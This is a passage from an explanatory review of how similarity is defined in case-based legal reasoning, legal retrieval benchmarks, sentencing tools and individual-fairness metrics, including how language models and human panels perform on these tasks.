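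A method that ignores sides altogether can produce odd results. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) uses one such method to decide credit card applications. In its example, the bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who also had a limited credit history, and too little income, but who had a long and stable employment history.

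Suppose a third applicant has a limited credit history, a stable employment history and enough income. She is better placed than the person the bank approved, but the method rejects her. It treats a past case as relevant only if the new case has all of its factors. The earlier rejection therefore applies to her, but the approval does not, because she lacks the factor "too little income". In Horty's models, removing a factor that counts against an applicant can only help, so she gets the card.

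Fungwacharakorn and colleagues focused mainly on another problem, that people must read every past case to record its factors. They had language models record the factors, then applied fixed rules to them. This did better than giving a language model all the cases in one prompt, but only when the new case had many factors. Using a model to find factors saves labour, but a person still has to choose which factors it looks for.

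### Naming the values behind the factors

A factor records which side a fact favours, but not why. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) lists a rationale for each of CATO's factors. Deception favours the plaintiff because he "was cheated of his property". Being the sole developer favours an employee because she should have property rights in her invention. All but one of the 26 rationales mention property. Someone who thought trade secret law should mainly protect workers' freedom to change jobs would probably want other factors on the list.

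In 2003, Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor proposed a model that uses such values to decide cases. Each factor comes with a value that the court would promote by deciding for the side it favours. Their best-known example uses three old disputes over wild animals:

| Case | What happened | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707) | A man who made his living by trapping ducks on his own pond sued a neighbour who frightened them away with a gun | plaintiff |
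| *Pierson v Post* (1805) | A man hunting a fox over open land sued another who killed and took it | defendant |
| *Young v Hitchens* (1844) | A fisherman closing his net around some fish sued a rival who slipped in and caught them | defendant |

None of the plaintiffs had caught the animals yet, which favours the defendant in all three cases. This factor promotes legal certainty, since letting people claim animals they were only chasing would lead to many more lawsuits. Making a living from the animals also counts in a party's favour, because ruling for that party rewards useful work, as does owning the land, because ruling for the landowner protects property.

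In *Keeble*, useful work and property together outweighed certainty. In *Pierson*, certainty prevailed when no other value weighed against it. If the court compares only factors, these decisions do not settle *Young*. *Pierson* differs because the plaintiff in *Young* was earning a living from the animals and the fox hunter was not. *Keeble* differs because the duck trapper owned the place where he was working and the plaintiff in *Young* did not, and because the plaintiff's rival in *Young* was also earning a living. The values suggest that the defendant in *Young* should win, because useful work counts for both fishermen but certainty counts only for the defendant.

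A critic can now dispute the decision more directly, perhaps by arguing that a rule allowing rivals to raid a closing net discourages useful work. But the model's ranking of values comes from what past courts preferred. If those courts gave property too much weight, the ranking will too, although critics will at least be able to see that preference.

### Can language models find the differences that matter?

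Lawyers treat some differences between two cases as more important than others. CATO handles this by grouping factors under broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret. Suppose the plaintiff in a precedent had a nondisclosure agreement, while the new plaintiff had none but locked up the documents. Her lawyer can downplay the difference if both facts count as efforts at secrecy. If nothing in the new case served the same purpose as the agreement, the defendant's lawyer can emphasise the difference.

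Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and her opponent cannot downplay it. In their example, a company without security measures lost a case against a former employee. In a new case, the company also has no security measures and has signed away confidentiality, but its former employee knew that the information was confidential. The employee's knowledge is a distinction, and it is significant because nothing in the earlier case showed that the defendant had been on notice. The waiver is not a distinction, because it makes the new case even stronger for the defendant, who won the earlier one.

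They used these rules to test six language models from 2025 on three tasks, with 253 examples of each. Every example had a new case and a precedent, each with four factors, and the prompt included the definitions. A fixed program worked out the correct answers. To score on the first or third task, a model had to list every correct distinction and no others.

| Model | Finds all distinctions | Judges whether one can be emphasised or downplayed | Finds all significant distinctions |
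|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 23% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100% | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100% | 30% | 0% |

The models could all identify which factors differed, but they struggled to combine that with the hierarchy of concerns. In one example, gpt-oss-120b wrongly called a distinction significant because it missed a factor in the precedent that supported the same broader issue. Most of the models wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. On the middle task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (pieces of words) before wrong answers and 3,081 before right ones.

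These scores are probably a poor guide to today's models, which are much stronger. The test is also narrow. The models worked with factor codes instead of reading court judgments, and the correct answer was whatever followed from CATO's hierarchy, so the test measures whether a model can apply somebody else's judgment about which differences matter. A lawyer who thought that locking up documents was a poor substitute for a signed agreement would fail an example that treated them as interchangeable, though she might well be right.

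Models may also learn factors from ordinary text without anyone listing them. Zhang and Ashley used language models to help write thousands of short passages, each describing one of CATO's factors, and recorded the internal activity of three small open models as they processed the passages. A simple classifier could use that activity to tell almost perfectly whether a passage contained a given factor, but a classifier that only counted words and pairs of words did about as well. The result shows that the models' internal activity contains information about the factors, but it doesn't show that the models use this information to decide which cases are alike.

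### How GPT-5 and federal judges treated the same precedents

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-5 an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run with 61 US federal judges. A passenger sues her friend after a car crash. The friends live in one state and crashed in another, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Her damages for pain and similar harms come to $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000.

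Half of the judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, and the other half in South Dakota. Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. In two precedents, South Dakota courts had applied the law of the state where both parties lived. In one, a South Dakota woman had fallen from the steps of a South Dakota company's bus in Missouri. In the other, one Nebraskan had defamed another in a letter sent to South Dakota.

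In the briefs, one lawyer relied on the precedents, and the other distinguished them because the events in those cases were spread across several states, while this crash and its injuries all happened in one. Klerman and Spamann treated the state where both friends lived as the correct answer in South Dakota.

GPT-5 gave the answer the researchers counted as correct in all 200 runs, and the judges gave it 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while two older models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, scored 50%. In one opinion, GPT-5 called the South Dakota precedents analogous and distinguished a Hawaii case that supported the opposite result. A human judge deciding for Kansas dismissed the friends' shared home in Nebraska as "trivial" compared with the crash, car rental and medical treatment, all in Kansas.

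The judges may have been trying to avoid the cap on damages. They applied it in 31% of cases, while the answers counted as correct required it in 46%. When following the South Dakota precedents would have capped a sympathetic plaintiff's damages, only about 18% of the judges followed them. That figure depends on a few people, because the 61 judges were spread over eight versions of the case.

Posner and Saran doubt that all of these departures were mistakes. In their view, South Dakota's standard lets a judge choose the place of the accident for several reasons, so some of the judges may have found a relevant difference where GPT-5 found none. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it applied the precedents consistently, but not that the bus accident and the letter were similar enough to this crash to decide it, which was what the two lawyers disputed. The 200 runs also come from one model, so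 their agreement is not like agreement among 200 judges.

In an earlier experiment, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes case and varied both the strength of the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. The model followed the precedent, as law students had done, while professional judges were more affected by sympathy. Neither experiment tests whether a model can find the right precedents, because the materials included them.

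### What legal search tests count as the right answer

To measure whether a search tool finds similar cases, researchers need a set of correct answers. Paying lawyers to compare thousands of cases is expensive, so researchers often use records that courts have already produced, such as citations. *UK-PRBENCH* (Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2026) takes paragraphs from UK judgments that cite a particular paragraph of an earlier judgment, hides the citation, and tests whether encoders can find the cited paragraph among 8,739 candidates.

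Without extra training, the best encoders ranked the cited paragraph first 40% of the time. Training on 15,363 similar examples raised that rate from 29% to 54% for one small encoder, nomic-embed-text-v1.5, but lowered it from 36% to 3% for another, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The trained nomic encoder had the cited paragraph in its top 50 results 88% of the time.

A citation is good evidence that a judge found an earlier paragraph useful, but Premasiri and Ranasinghe acknowledge that uncited paragraphs may be relevant too. An encoder gets no credit for ranking one of those first. The training also uses other paragraphs from the cited judgment as examples of what not to match, although some may discuss the same point.

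Judges also cite cases to distinguish them, which means explaining why they do not apply. A citation is therefore an ambiguous sign that two cases are alike. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests whether language models can classify how later cases treat a precedent, and 132 of its 286 labels are "distinguished by". The collection contains few neutral citations, so this share does not measure how often judges distinguish the cases they cite. *UK-PRBENCH* identifies citations by their format, so a paragraph that a judge cited only to distinguish it can still be the correct answer.

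The test also differs from ordinary legal research. The judge who wrote the citing paragraph already knew which precedent she was discussing and may have borrowed its language, while a lawyer with a new client has only the client's story. A tool could therefore do well on the test and much worse when a lawyer uses it.

*LegalCiteBench* (2026) comes closer to that situation. In one of its tasks, a language model rewrites a summary of a real case as if a lawyer were describing a client's problem to a colleague, removes the names, and ends by asking which precedents address similar issues. However, the only answer marked correct is the case that the description came from. A system that named an excellent precedent from another court would be marked wrong, because the task really tests whether it can recognise a disguised case.

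*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests based on Korean court decisions, also uses the cases cited in the original decision as correct answers and unrelated cases as wrong ones. Three Korean attorneys reviewed the items and removed any they could not agree on. This review should catch many bad answers, but it takes far more work than collecting citations automatically. Many of the 13 language models tested had trouble picking out the right precedents.

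Czech courts are not formally bound by precedent, and judges there cite cases for many different reasons. Novotna and Harasta (2025), in *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels*, therefore used keywords instead of citations. Staff at the Czech Constitutional Court label its decisions with keywords from a list of 713. Novotna and Harasta scored the similarity of two decisions A and B like this:

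similarity = (total weight of the keywords they share) / (total weight of all the keywords that either has)

The weight of a keyword is log(N / n), where N is the number of decisions with keywords and n is the number with that particular keyword. A keyword in a tenth of the decisions weighs 2.3, and one in a thousandth weighs 6.9, so sharing the rarer keyword counts three times as much. This is a standard method in search, and it often makes sense because a rare keyword is more informative about a decision's subject. But a right may come up often because it is important, and the formula still gives it little weight.

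Novotna and Harasta compared a general encoder from OpenAI with one they had trained on about 30,000 of the court's own decisions. They counted a result as relevant if it scored at least 0.20. On average, 26% of the OpenAI encoder's top ten results were relevant by this measure, against 11% for the better version of their own encoder. When they raised the cut-off to 0.28, the figures fell to 17% and 6%. The OpenAI encoder did better at both cut-offs, but the share of its results that counted as relevant depended on which cut-off the researchers chose.

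Novotna and Harasta also give an example of similar decisions that the keywords fail to match. Five of the court's decisions concern whether the right against self-incrimination protects a suspect who refuses to give a DNA sample, and they say that a search on this topic should return all five. But the keyword similarity scores between these decisions range from only 0.11 to 0.33, and just three of the ten pairs reach the stricter cut-off. The staff who chose the keywords had changed over the years and had no firm rules to follow. An encoder that correctly grouped these decisions would score lower because different clerks had described them differently.

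Even perfect keywords would not show which way a court decided. Two of those five decisions reached different conclusions about how far the right extends, so the court later had to settle the matter. Embeddings have a related weakness. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) had a language model write short legal claims based on US Supreme Court cases, then looked for claims from different cases that contradicted each other. About 95% of the contradictions they found had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.95. For claims that made the same point, the range was 0.80 to 0.97. A lawyer who sees a score of 0.9 therefore knows that two claims are probably about the same subject, but not whether one supports the other.

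### Two official definitions of a similar case

In July 2020, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that requires judges to search for similar cases in certain situations. The aim, according to the Library of Congress in *China* (2020), is to make decisions more consistent. The guidance defines a similar case as one that courts have already decided and that resembles the pending case in its basic facts, disputed issues and legal questions.

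This definition lists the respects in which cases should be compared, as Goodman demanded, but it gives no weights. Suppose one past case has almost the same facts as the new one but depends on a different legal question, and a second has the same legal question but rather different facts. The judge has to decide which is more similar, or whether either is similar enough. A search tool that follows the guidance would need a way to decide this, which the definition does not provide.

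The guidance is more specific about where judges should look. Reed Smith's *Discussion of the New SPC Guidance and its practical implications* (2020) gives the order, which also sets the priority:

1. guiding cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects and publishes
2. the Supreme People's Court's typical cases and its own rulings
3. reference cases and decisions from the higher court of the province
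4. decisions of the court one level up and of the judge's own court

According to the law firm Han Kun, only the guiding cases are binding in practice, and the others are for reference. A moderately similar guiding case can therefore matter more than a nearly identical case from the judge's own court. A contributor to the Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog about the court, argues that these searches are mainly meant to keep the court system consistent, not to follow precedent as common-law courts do. If so, the priority given to higher courts makes sense, though it has little to do with how alike the cases are.

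The US Sentencing Commission defines similarity much more exactly. Its online tool, Judiciary Sentencing Information (JSIN), gives judges the sentences that similar federal defendants received over the previous five years. The user enters the sentencing guideline for the crime, the defendant's final offence level (1 to 43), one of six criminal history categories and, for drug trafficking, the main drug. The tool then shows the average and median sentences of the defendants who match on all of these inputs.

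The offence level is itself a sum of weights. It starts at 20 for robbery. Showing a gun adds 5, showing a knife adds 3, and robbing a bank adds 2. Someone who shows a gun in a shop and someone who shows a knife in a bank therefore both reach 25 and can count as similar. Pleading guilty usually lowers the level by 2 or 3, so a person who pleads guilty to a more serious robbery can match a person who went to trial for a less serious one. Anyone can look up these numbers and argue that a gun should count for more, or a guilty plea for less.

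JSIN also leaves out defendants who got shorter sentences for helping prosecutors, on the view that their cooperation makes them different. It does not separate defendants by age, health or family responsibilities, although a judge may consider these when choosing a sentence. A 19-year-old and a 50-year-old with the same guideline, offence level and criminal history get the same comparison group. A judge who thinks youth should matter has to adjust for it herself, and JSIN does not show how many of the sentences behind the median were already adjusted for it.

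## Who should decide how similar two people are?

In 2011, a group of computer scientists proposed a fairness test for programs that make decisions about people. The test needs a measure of how similar any two people are, which the group expected would usually come from an outside body rather than the decision-maker. Researchers have since tried to build such measures from the judgments of experts, former jurors and members of the public.

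### Individual fairness

Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for a given task receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wrote it as a condition on every pair of people x and y:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

M is the program that makes the decisions. For each person x, it assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and Mx is the set of those probabilities. D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and d measures how different the people are for the task, here on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the distance-based version of "treat like cases alike", with probabilities instead of fixed outcomes.

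One way to compute D is to add up the differences in probability across all the outcomes and halve the total. If the only outcomes are yes and no, D is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. Two people with equal chances can get opposite results, as in the lottery for driving licences, and the program still passes.

Dwork and colleagues were thinking partly of online advertising. A tracking company had sorted website visitors into 66 groups by details such as income and shopping habits, and Capital One used the groups to choose which credit cards to show each visitor. The researchers wanted a guarantee that did not depend on trusting the seller. In their scheme, the seller states what it stands to gain or lose from each outcome, and a program finds the outcome probabilities that are best for the seller among those that satisfy the condition for every pair of people.

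For example, suppose a bank expects to make £1,000 by lending to Ann and to lose money by lending to Ben. The measure puts them 0.2 apart, perhaps because it ignores the postcode that makes Ben look risky. Their chances of a loan can then differ by at most 20 percentage points. The bank's best option depends on how much it expects to lose on Ben:

| Expected loss on Ben | Ann's chance | Ben's chance | Bank's expected profit |
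|---|---|---|---|
| £400 | 100% | 80% | £680 |
| £1,500 | 20% | 0% | £200 |

In the first row, being similar to Ann gives Ben a good chance of a loan. In the second, the similarity greatly reduces Ann's chance and doesn't help Ben. The measure limits the gap between their chances, but the bank's interests determine whether the bank narrows that gap by treating Ben better or Ann worse.

The main alternative is group fairness, which compares statistics for whole groups, such as the share of Black and white applicants that a college admits. A college could equalise those shares by vetting white applicants carefully and picking Black applicants at random. A hard-working Black applicant who lost out to a weaker one would have good reason to complain. Individual fairness can detect this problem because it compares applicants one by one.

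### What the verdict depends on

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example of the test at work. Two college applicants have similar grades and test scores and went to the same high school, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The measure ignores family wealth, so the distance between them is only 0.01. The program gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other a 0.7 chance:

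D = ½ × (|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2

Since 0.2 is greater than 0.01, the program fails. Fleisher suggests that it might have learned to favour wealth from past admissions.

The result depends on leaving family wealth out of d. If the college had included it, and the distance had been 0.25, the program would have passed with the same probabilities. Leaving wealth out may well be right, but the reason is a moral view about admissions that the formula does not contain.

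Any program can pass under some measure, as lecture slides from the University of Waterloo point out. As with the driving age, someone only has to build the program's own decisions into the measure. A college that chose its own measure could therefore certify almost any program, which is a good reason to let someone else choose.

### Fleisher's four objections

Fleisher thinks individual fairness is a useful tool, but that it doesn't define fairness and no one should rely on it alone. His first objection is that a program can treat everyone equally badly and still satisfy the condition. A college that rejects every applicant satisfies it, and so does a program that raises every defendant's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Dwork and colleagues had already noted that giving everyone the same probabilities always satisfies the condition.

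They can reply that the condition is only half of their scheme, and that a college that needs students would lose by rejecting every applicant. This reply does not work when harsh treatment benefits the decision-maker, as it did when Ann's chance fell to 20%. Another reply is that such treatment is wrong but not *unfair*. Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant who called it unfair would be using the word correctly. Even if he is wrong about the word, meeting the condition does not show that a program treats people acceptably.

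The second objection is that the people who supply the similarity judgments may be biased. Suppose 100 people each estimate the distance between a native-born applicant and an equally qualified immigrant. If some guess too high and others too low, averaging will remove much of the error. But if most of them add 0.1 because of a prejudice they don't know they have, the average will be too high by nearly that much, however many people take part. Fleisher proposes also checking the program's decisions against group statistics, since a prejudice that can't be seen in any one pair may produce a clear gap between groups. This is a good safeguard, although someone still has to choose the groups and the statistic.

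The third objection is that nobody can build the measure without first deciding what is fair. Fleisher compares two colleges whose programs both take race into account. One program learns to prefer white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other counts a Black applicant who scored 1250 on the SAT, an American admissions test, as similar to a white applicant who scored 1400, because the test may be biased and Black students typically have less access to test preparation. Each program can pass under a suitable measure, so anyone who thinks only the second is fair must have a reason from outside the formula.

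The best reply is that the measure records moral judgments and the formula applies them. If a college has decided that wealth should not matter, the test can find the pairs of applicants for whom it did. Fleisher accepts this reply, which preserves the test as a practical tool. But accepting it means giving up the claim that individual fairness explains what fairness is, much as Westen's critics had to concede that equality needs a standard from outside itself.

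Fleisher's last objection is that some values can't go on a single scale. An admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are identical. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't decide. Fleisher imagines an ideal applicant, Alice, and reasons as follows:

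1. The committee could not choose between Bridget and Claire, so they are equally far from Alice.
2. It still can't choose, so Bridget and the improved Claire are equally far from Alice.
3. The improved Claire is better than the original Claire, so she is closer to Alice.

No set of numbers can satisfy all three. Fleisher considers replacing the distances with a partial ranking, much as HYPO leaves some precedents unranked. But a ranking would not show how large a difference in treatment is acceptable.

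A stronger reply is to reject the first step, because being unable to choose between two people does not make them equally far from an ideal. Individual fairness only needs the measure to limit how differently the college may treat them, not to determine who is better. Without contradiction, the distance could be 0.05 between Bridget and either version of Claire, and 0.01 between the two versions of Claire, while the committee remains undecided. Part of the objection still holds, though, because a committee that cannot weigh charity work against science prizes may have no good reason to choose 0.05 over 0.15.

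### A regulator or another public body

Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to continual revision. They expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. Where the true similarities are unknown, they suggested using the best approximation society can agree on. Lenders and colleges already compare people by credit scores and test results, so the proposal was partly to make existing measures public.

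Some existing rules about credit records work in a similar way. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that a bankruptcy disappears from an American's credit report after seven or ten years, depending on the type. Two borrowers whose histories differ only in a bankruptcy eleven years ago therefore look identical to a lender. They also describe an update to a tool used before criminal trials, under which missed court dates stop counting against a defendant after a set time. An old bankruptcy might still help predict default, but the rule reflects a view about how long past trouble should count against someone. A public body has a better claim than a bank to make that choice, because it can hear from borrowers as well as lenders and has less to gain from the outcome.

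Removing one feature from a record is much easier than setting a distance for every pair of people, since a thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs. But removing a feature may not be enough. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, warn that seemingly harmless details, such as a person's favourite kind of music, can be linked to membership of a protected group. A regulator that removed race from the measure but left in music, education and postcode might find that the distances had hardly changed.

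Dwork and colleagues also considered letting the people being judged help choose the measure, perhaps from a menu of options that each protect different attributes. This would give them some control, but it could cause conflicts. If Ann wants family wealth to count and Ben doesn't, they need some way to settle how similar they are. The researchers left open whether different people could have different measures.

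Even with an agreed measure, a decision-maker has to know which people to compare. Banks decide on loans one at a time, and Gupta and Kamble propose comparing each applicant only with earlier ones. A bank would pass their test if it lent Ann £5,000 and later lent £8,000 to Ben, a similar applicant, but fail if Ben got the smaller loan. They liken this to precedent. The test lets a bank start cautiously and become more generous as it learns who repays. Ann may still feel that the bank treated her unfairly, and the test provides no justification for her smaller loan except that she applied earlier.

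### A fair-minded arbiter

A regulator could instead choose a trustworthy person and ask her about particular cases. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, designed a way to do this with as few difficult questions as possible. She assumes a "human fairness arbiter" who knows the field, has no explicit biases and can recognise similar people without having to explain how. The arbiter answers two kinds of question:

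- Is Ann more similar to Ben or to Cara?
- How far apart are Ann and Ben, as a number from 0 to 1?

The comparison is much easier to make than the numerical estimate. Ilvento's method therefore uses comparisons for most of the work:

1. Choose one person as a reference point, say Ann.
2. Use comparisons to put everyone else in order of their distance from Ann.
3. Ask for the exact distance from Ann to the first and last people in the list.
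4. If those two distances differ by more than a chosen margin, split the list in half and repeat the third step for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that part of the list the first person's distance.
5. Estimate the distance between any two people x and y as the difference between their distances from Ann:

d_Ann(x, y) = |d(Ann, x) − d(Ann, y)|

Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the ordered list runs from 0.05 to 0.65. That range is wider than the margin, so the program splits the list in half. If the first half runs only from 0.05 to 0.12, the program gives everyone in it the value 0.05, and the arbiter has no more numerical questions to answer about them. Sorting a list of 1,000 people takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, but the number of numerical questions grows far more slowly than the number of people.

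The last step uses the triangle inequality, which guarantees that the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than a small rounding error. If Ben is 0.3 from Ann and Cara is 0.5 from her, Ben and Cara must be at least 0.2 apart. As Ilvento points out, an underestimate can't let an unfair program pass, because a smaller d makes the condition stricter.

But underestimates can also harm people. If Ben and Dan are both 0.3 from Ann, the method puts them at distance 0 from each other, although the true distance could be as much as 0.6. The bank must then give them the same chance of a loan, even if the arbiter would have said that Ben deserved a much better one. Ilvento reduces this problem by repeating the process with other reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair. How many to use is partly a question of effort, but it also affects people like Ben, who lose out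 when the estimate is too low.

The method also assumes that there is only one arbiter, or that all arbiters agree, and that the arbiter never contradicts herself or changes her mind. A second version allows her numbers to be slightly off and lets her declare a comparison too close to call.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the numerical questions altogether and let the experts make mistakes. They assume that an expert is more likely to answer correctly when the difference is large. The probability of saying that person i is closer to k than to j is:

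exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))]

If the squared distances are 2 to j and 1 to k, the expert gives the right answer, k, about 73% of the time, and if they are 4 and 1, about 95% of the time. The algorithm searches for the weights on people's features that make the experts' answers most likely. Olson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, its estimate approaches the true measure as it is given data on more people and runs for longer.

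The proof assumes that there is a true measure and that the experts' errors are random. One of the paper's examples is a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. An expert says which of two X-rays is more like a third in its evidence of the disease. Doctors are the obvious people to ask, and later tests can show whether they were right. In college admissions, no later test can show how similar a volunteer is to a science prizewinner. If all the experts undervalue volunteering, the algorithm will learn to undervalue it too.

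### Former jurors rating defendants

Asking a crowd avoids relying on one person's opinion. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed attention checks and did not rush. Each participant read short descriptions of the same 200 defendants, taken from the records ProPublica had used to study COMPAS. They rated how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years, said whether the defendant should get bail, and said how confident they were in that answer.

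The researchers inferred how similar two defendants were from the risk ratings instead of asking directly, on the theory that people's judgments contain a hidden measure of similarity. Two of their three methods treated defendants with the same rating as similar. The third used comparisons, so that a defendant rated 2 was more similar to one rated 3 than to one rated 5. The researchers fitted each measure to 140 defendants and tested it on the other 60.

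The learned measures were only slightly better than straight-line distance at predicting a defendant's rating from his five nearest neighbours, but clearly better at reproducing the comparisons. In a separate test on COMPAS's own scores, straight-line distance got 31 to 40% of comparisons wrong, depending on how large a difference in scores the test required. The better learned measure got 29 to 38% wrong. The improvement was never more than 5 percentage points, though Wang and colleagues call it large.

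A more basic problem is that the participants were asked for a prediction, and they earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant went on to reoffend. Suppose two defendants get the same risk rating, one because he is 19 and the other because he has a long criminal record. Two of the methods would treat them as similar. Someone could agree with both ratings and still think it wrong to hold a person's age against him.

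Even when participants gave the same risk rating, they disagreed about granting bail. On average, they would have granted bail to 19% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant would have granted it to 76.5% of them and at least one to none. A similarity measure learned from the risk ratings leaves out this disagreement, even though the disagreement is closer to what a fairness measure needs to capture.

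### Stakeholders judging pairs

More recent studies ask people directly about fairness. The principle that similar people should get similar decisions seems to come naturally to them. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), most participants' own definitions of fairness amounted to this principle, though they also brought up equality between groups when discussing how to measure it. Pairs of people are also easier to judge than groups. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), which studied whether a person's effort should count, used individual fairness in its experiment because many people struggle to work out group percentages in their heads.

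*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) uses people's judgments of fairness to compare similarity measures. Online workers see two defendants whom a measure rates as highly similar but who received very different risk scores. If the measure is good, the workers should find the gap unfair. Each time a worker calls it fair, the measure gets a point for "badness". Comparing the scores of measures with and without a feature such as age can suggest whether to include it.

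This is a clever way to test a value judgment without asking anyone to set weights. However, each worker sees only the features that one measure uses, so a worker testing a measure without age can't justify a gap by pointing out that one defendant is much older. The measure could look better than it would if she had seen the whole file.

*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) separates two questions that the formula combines: how similar two people are, and how large a gap in treatment is acceptable. It also uses ProPublica's data. For each of two communities, Black and white, 10 people judged the similarity of 500 pairs of defendants. Another 30 Black and 30 white participants then each judged whether the gap in scores was acceptable for 200 pairs of defendants from their own community, all already classed as similar.

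This design can show when two communities agree about who is similar but disagree about how much unequal treatment to tolerate. But it leaves out comparisons between a Black defendant and a white one, which are central to most complaints of racial bias. Dwork and colleagues had thought that programs could learn distances within a group fairly easily, and that human insight might be most necessary for comparisons between groups.

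No study can ask about every pair. The 2018 paper *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* explains that checking a sample of pairs can't guarantee that the condition holds for all of them, and proposes a weaker guarantee. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses a similar shortage of judgments for people connected in a network. Both papers help make better use of limited information, but they don't settle whose judgments to collect.

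### How the records relate to the people

Everyone who compares people from their files, whether a regulator, an arbiter or a juror, has to assume something about how those files relate to the people. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities that a decision-maker cares about from the data it can record. A college may care about grit, for example, but it can only observe something like a score on a questionnaire. They describe two assumptions about the connection:

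- "What you see is what you get" means that distances in the data closely match distances in the qualities that matter.
- "We're all equal" means that groups such as races or social classes have nearly the same spread of those qualities, so any large gap between groups in the data comes from somewhere else.

Fleisher's two applicants have SAT scores of 1400 and 1250. Suppose the average score is 1200 in the first applicant's group and 1050 in the second's. On the first assumption, the applicants are 150 points apart. On the second, each is 200 points above their group's average, so a college could reasonably treat them as equals. Even an unprejudiced arbiter has to choose one of these readings, or something in between, before she can answer any questions.

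Friedler and colleagues show that individual fairness works as intended if the data are accurate. If the data exaggerate the differences between groups, a program that faithfully follows distances in the data will reproduce the distortion in its decisions. They therefore argue that we cannot know the measure Dwork and colleagues had in mind, which compares people's real qualities, unless we assume that the data are accurate or know how they are distorted.

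Evidence can help with part of this choice. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that some verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African-American students, which is a reason to doubt that the scores mean the same for everyone. But they also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups differ today but the college should ignore the difference because its causes, such as bad schools, are outside the applicants' control. That is a value judgment that no study of the test could confirm or refute. The two readings lead to the same mathematics, so a college could adopt the assumption without deciding which reading it believes.

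### Asking about facts and asking about norms

The wording of the question can also change the answer. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), using invented rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in meals. For each rule, they collected 2,000 photographs or comments.

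One group of online workers did not see the rule and only said whether each of the three banned features was present. If a worker found any of them, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another group read the rule and said whether each item broke it. Twenty people in each group judged every item. Logically, the two methods should give the same results, because an item breaks the rule exactly when it has at least one of the banned features.

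People were less willing to say that an item broke the rule than that it had a banned feature. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups' answers differed by a statistically significant amount for 38% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about most.

Balagopalan and colleagues checked whether the gap arose only because the second group knew more about the purpose of the task. They told a third group, for instance, that the question was whether meals were "healthy and wholesome", but still asked only about features. The gap remained. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, whereas a mistake about sugar only misdescribes a meal.

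Programs trained on the answers about features also reported violations more often where people who had read the rule saw none. This reduced accuracy as much as throwing away between half and 95% of the training data. If people only recorded facts when they labelled past cases, a system that copies those labels, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, could find violations that the same people would have excused.

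The workers judged single items under simple, made-up rules, so the study doesn't show that judgments about pairs of people would change in the same way, but it is a good reason to check. "How alike are these two borrowers?" sounds like a request for a description, and people may answer it by comparing whatever is in the files. "Would it be wrong to give one of them a loan and not the other?" asks them to consider how a mistake would affect someone. The second question is closer to what a regulator needs to know, because d limits how differently a bank may treat people. A regulator that delegates the measure to a panel therefore still makes part of the decision when it writes the questions.

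## How strongly do similar past cases steer language models and agents?

A similarity measure can change a decision only if the system follows the cases the measure selects. A nearest-neighbour classifier always follows them, because it has no other basis for its decision. A language model usually also has written rules and the facts of the new case, so it could ignore the past cases.

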